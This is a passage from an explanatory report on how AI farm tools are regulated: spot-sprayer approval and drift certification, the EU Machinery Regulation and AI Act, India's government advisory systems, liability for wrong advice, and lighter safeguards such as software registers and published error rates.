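Germany's Julius Kühn Institute, the federal research centre for crops, offers equipment makers a voluntary approval that combines technical tests with a season of practical use. It covers how evenly the machine sprays, how much liquid stays in the tank, cleaning, pump capacity, boom stability and work safety. Makers can also ask the institute to check whether their equipment complies with the German Plant Protection Act, according to FIM Portal's *Anforderungen zum Inverkehrbringen von Pflanzenschutzgeräten Prüfung* (2024). The institute does not list weed recognition among its approval criteria.

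The ARA has official recognition for reducing spray drift. IPLO's *Informatieblad Ecorobotix ARA High Precision Spot Sprayer 1.0* (2024) puts it in the Dutch class for 95% less drift, and Ecorobotix's *ARA precision sprayer certified to reduce plant protection product drift by 95%* reports a similar German listing. Ecorobotix commissioned and paid for a Dutch evaluation by van Steenbergen, de Hoog and colleagues, *Spray drift evaluation of the Ecorobotix ARA spot sprayer*. The listing is useful because drift affects neighbours and wildlife, but a farmer could easily mistake it for approval of the whole machine. It doesn't show that the machine detects weeds well, since a detector that missed half of them would open fewer nozzles and, if anything, reduce drift further.

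### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Manufacturers generally assess their own machines, as the industry association CEMA explains in *The new machinery regulation is published*. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the categories that an outside body must assess, including safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function.

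A camera that stops a driverless sprayer when someone steps in front of it performs a safety function, but a camera that looks for weeds normally does not. The regulation still requires makers to design pesticide machinery so that it deposits the product on target areas, and to test each type of machine. The maker can run these tests itself, and the regulation does not specify a detection rate. It is also unclear whether the target area of a spot sprayer is the field or each weed.

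The AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of Annex III fields. The only insurance the annex lists is life and health insurance.

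| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disease app or farm chatbot | No | Farm advice is not in Annex III |
| Model that prices crop insurance or estimates losses | No | Annex III covers only life and health insurance |
| Camera that finds weeds | Probably not | Its purpose is to save herbicide, and the machine normally needs no outside assessment |
| Camera that stops a driverless sprayer for a person | Possibly | It protects people, but outside assessment depends on whether the model is "self-evolving" |

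The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the answer for weed cameras clearer in July 2026. Under it, a system does not perform a safety function if its maker intends it solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. Some doubt remains because the new definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, and a crop is property. A lawyer could argue that a detector qualifies if its failure might kill a whole crop with herbicide. The argument would probably fail, since the sprayer would still not need outside assessment.

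The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a fixed score. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. For a spot sprayer, a published hit rate would be an improvement, because See & Spray operators now see only the names of the settings. High-risk status would also require monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

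Outside the high-risk class, the duties are light. A chatbot's provider must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. A farm business that uses AI must support its staff in learning about it, but under the Omnibus nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

### India, where the government gives the advice

India's government runs the National Pest Surveillance System, and in 2025 its agriculture ministry also texted about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. Many farmers sow when they expect the rains, so a wrong forecast could lead millions of them to plant at the wrong time.

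India's Insecticides Act of 1968 requires pesticides to be registered, but not the software that recommends them. The government's November 2025 AI guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. The ministry can therefore develop, promote and judge its own system. It is also better placed than most companies to measure errors and publish the results, because it has extension workers across the country and no sales to lose.

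### Who pays for a wrong answer

The farmer usually bears the loss from bad advice. US federal crop insurance covers plant disease, but the policies for major grains exclude damage from insufficient or improper disease control. They also exclude losses caused by not following good farming practices, which the policies tie to what agricultural experts recognise in the area. A chat log showing that the farmer followed the software's advice would not prove that the farmer had met this standard.

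Software vendors typically disclaim responsibility for crop results and limit their liability to a refund. American commercial law generally allows such terms between businesses unless a court finds them unconscionable. For a free app like the one Wu used, a refund is worth nothing. A human adviser who makes a careless recommendation can be liable for negligence. An adviser who simply passed on an app's answer might therefore have to compensate the farmer, and the vendor's disclaimer could then keep the adviser from recovering that money from the vendor.

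The most relevant American precedent is *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal pesticide law does not prevent farmers from suing over defective design, negligent testing or a broken express warranty. In 2000, Texas farmers had sprayed their peanuts with Strongarm, a herbicide whose label recommended it wherever peanuts grow, and they said it stunted the crop in alkaline soil. The EPA had never checked the recommendation, because it had long since stopped requiring companies to submit proof that most farm pesticides work. The alleged fault resembles distribution shift, since the advice may have been sound for most peanut soils and wrong for some. A farmer with a similar complaint about software could argue that the vendor broke a promise of a certain accuracy, but a vendor can avoid this claim by making no such promise.

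Courts have begun to decide cases about chatbots in other fields. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A farm supplier whose chatbot recommends the supplier's own products would be in a similar position. In a decision reported in January 2026, however, China's Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim over a chatbot's false information about a university. The court treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to show that the provider was at fault. Wu would probably also have to show fault.

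European farmers will gain little from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries and for damage to private property without proving fault, but it excludes property used only for professional purposes, such as a commercial crop. In India, the Supreme Court held in 2012 that farmers who bought defective seed could claim as consumers. But Indian consumer law excludes free services, so a farmer misled by a free government app probably cannot claim under it.

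### Approval before use

Lawsuits are a weak safeguard against errors that affect many farms. Few affected farmers are likely to suspect the tool and have kept the evidence, and a small developer could not pay for all the losses. An approval test could prevent some of the harm.

Approval would also protect people who never agreed to the vendor's terms. Herbicide can drift onto a neighbour's vegetables, and resistant weeds spread between farms. The farmer who chooses the app has little reason to consider these harms to others. Governments require approval for pesticides for the same reason.

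The main objection is that delay harms farmers who have no other advice. In the earlier comparison of sources of advice, even the tool with 50% sensitivity left these farmers better off in both ordinary and outbreak years. Keeping it off the market would help only farmers who have a better option, such as the dealer's blanket spraying in an outbreak year.

Testing would also be expensive. Suppose a regulator applied the PP 1/333 minimum of 60 data points to each combination of crop and disease in each region. For an app that covers 50 combinations in five regions, experts would have to check 15,000 cases, and an update could require them to start again. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones. If approval left farmers with only one or two suppliers, the same error could be more likely to affect many farms.

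Nobody measures the accuracy of human advisers, as opponents can also point out, but many advisers need qualifications. California licenses people who recommend pesticides for farm use, and the EU directive requires training and certificates for advisers. An exam doesn't measure how often someone misidentifies a disease in the field. But one adviser's mistakes reach perhaps a hundred farms, whereas a popular app's can reach all its users in a week. This difference is a good reason to hold widely used software to a higher standard than a person, though it hardly justifies demanding full approval for an app with 200 users.

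### Options short of approval

The cheapest safeguard would be a rule requiring software to check the official register for the crop and country before recommending a pesticide. This could have stopped the recipe that Wu received, though it would not correct a wrong diagnosis. Regulators would need to keep their registers up to date and publish them in a form that software can read.

If officials registered the software itself, they would have a record of the vendor, the current version, the crops and regions it covers, and the number of farms that use it. When a fault appeared, they would know whom to warn. They could also set stricter rules for tools used on more than a certain number of farms, or for machines that spray without a person approving each treatment.

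Publishing local error rates would help farmers choose a tool. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 380 checked cases per region. For a rare disease, a random sample of that size would include too few diseased fields. If 5% of fields are diseased, 380 fields would include only about 19 diseased ones, and a tool that finds 17 of those 19 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 69% to 97%. Testers would have to seek out more diseased fields and report sensitivity and specificity separately.

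American pesticide companies must tell the EPA about harmful effects they learn of, including damage to plants, but developers of advice software have no such duty. Extending the duty to these developers would preserve evidence that they now hold privately. Officials could use the reports to find faults, but not to estimate error rates.

Regulators could also require makers to release sprayer updates in stages and keep the old version available. The delay would be short compared with the delay from full approval.

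The EPA could encourage better evidence without a new approval system. It could reserve its fourth runoff point for sprayers whose makers publish independently measured hit rates for each setting and major weed. Farmers could still use any sprayer, but makers would have a commercial reason to test the cameras and publish the results.
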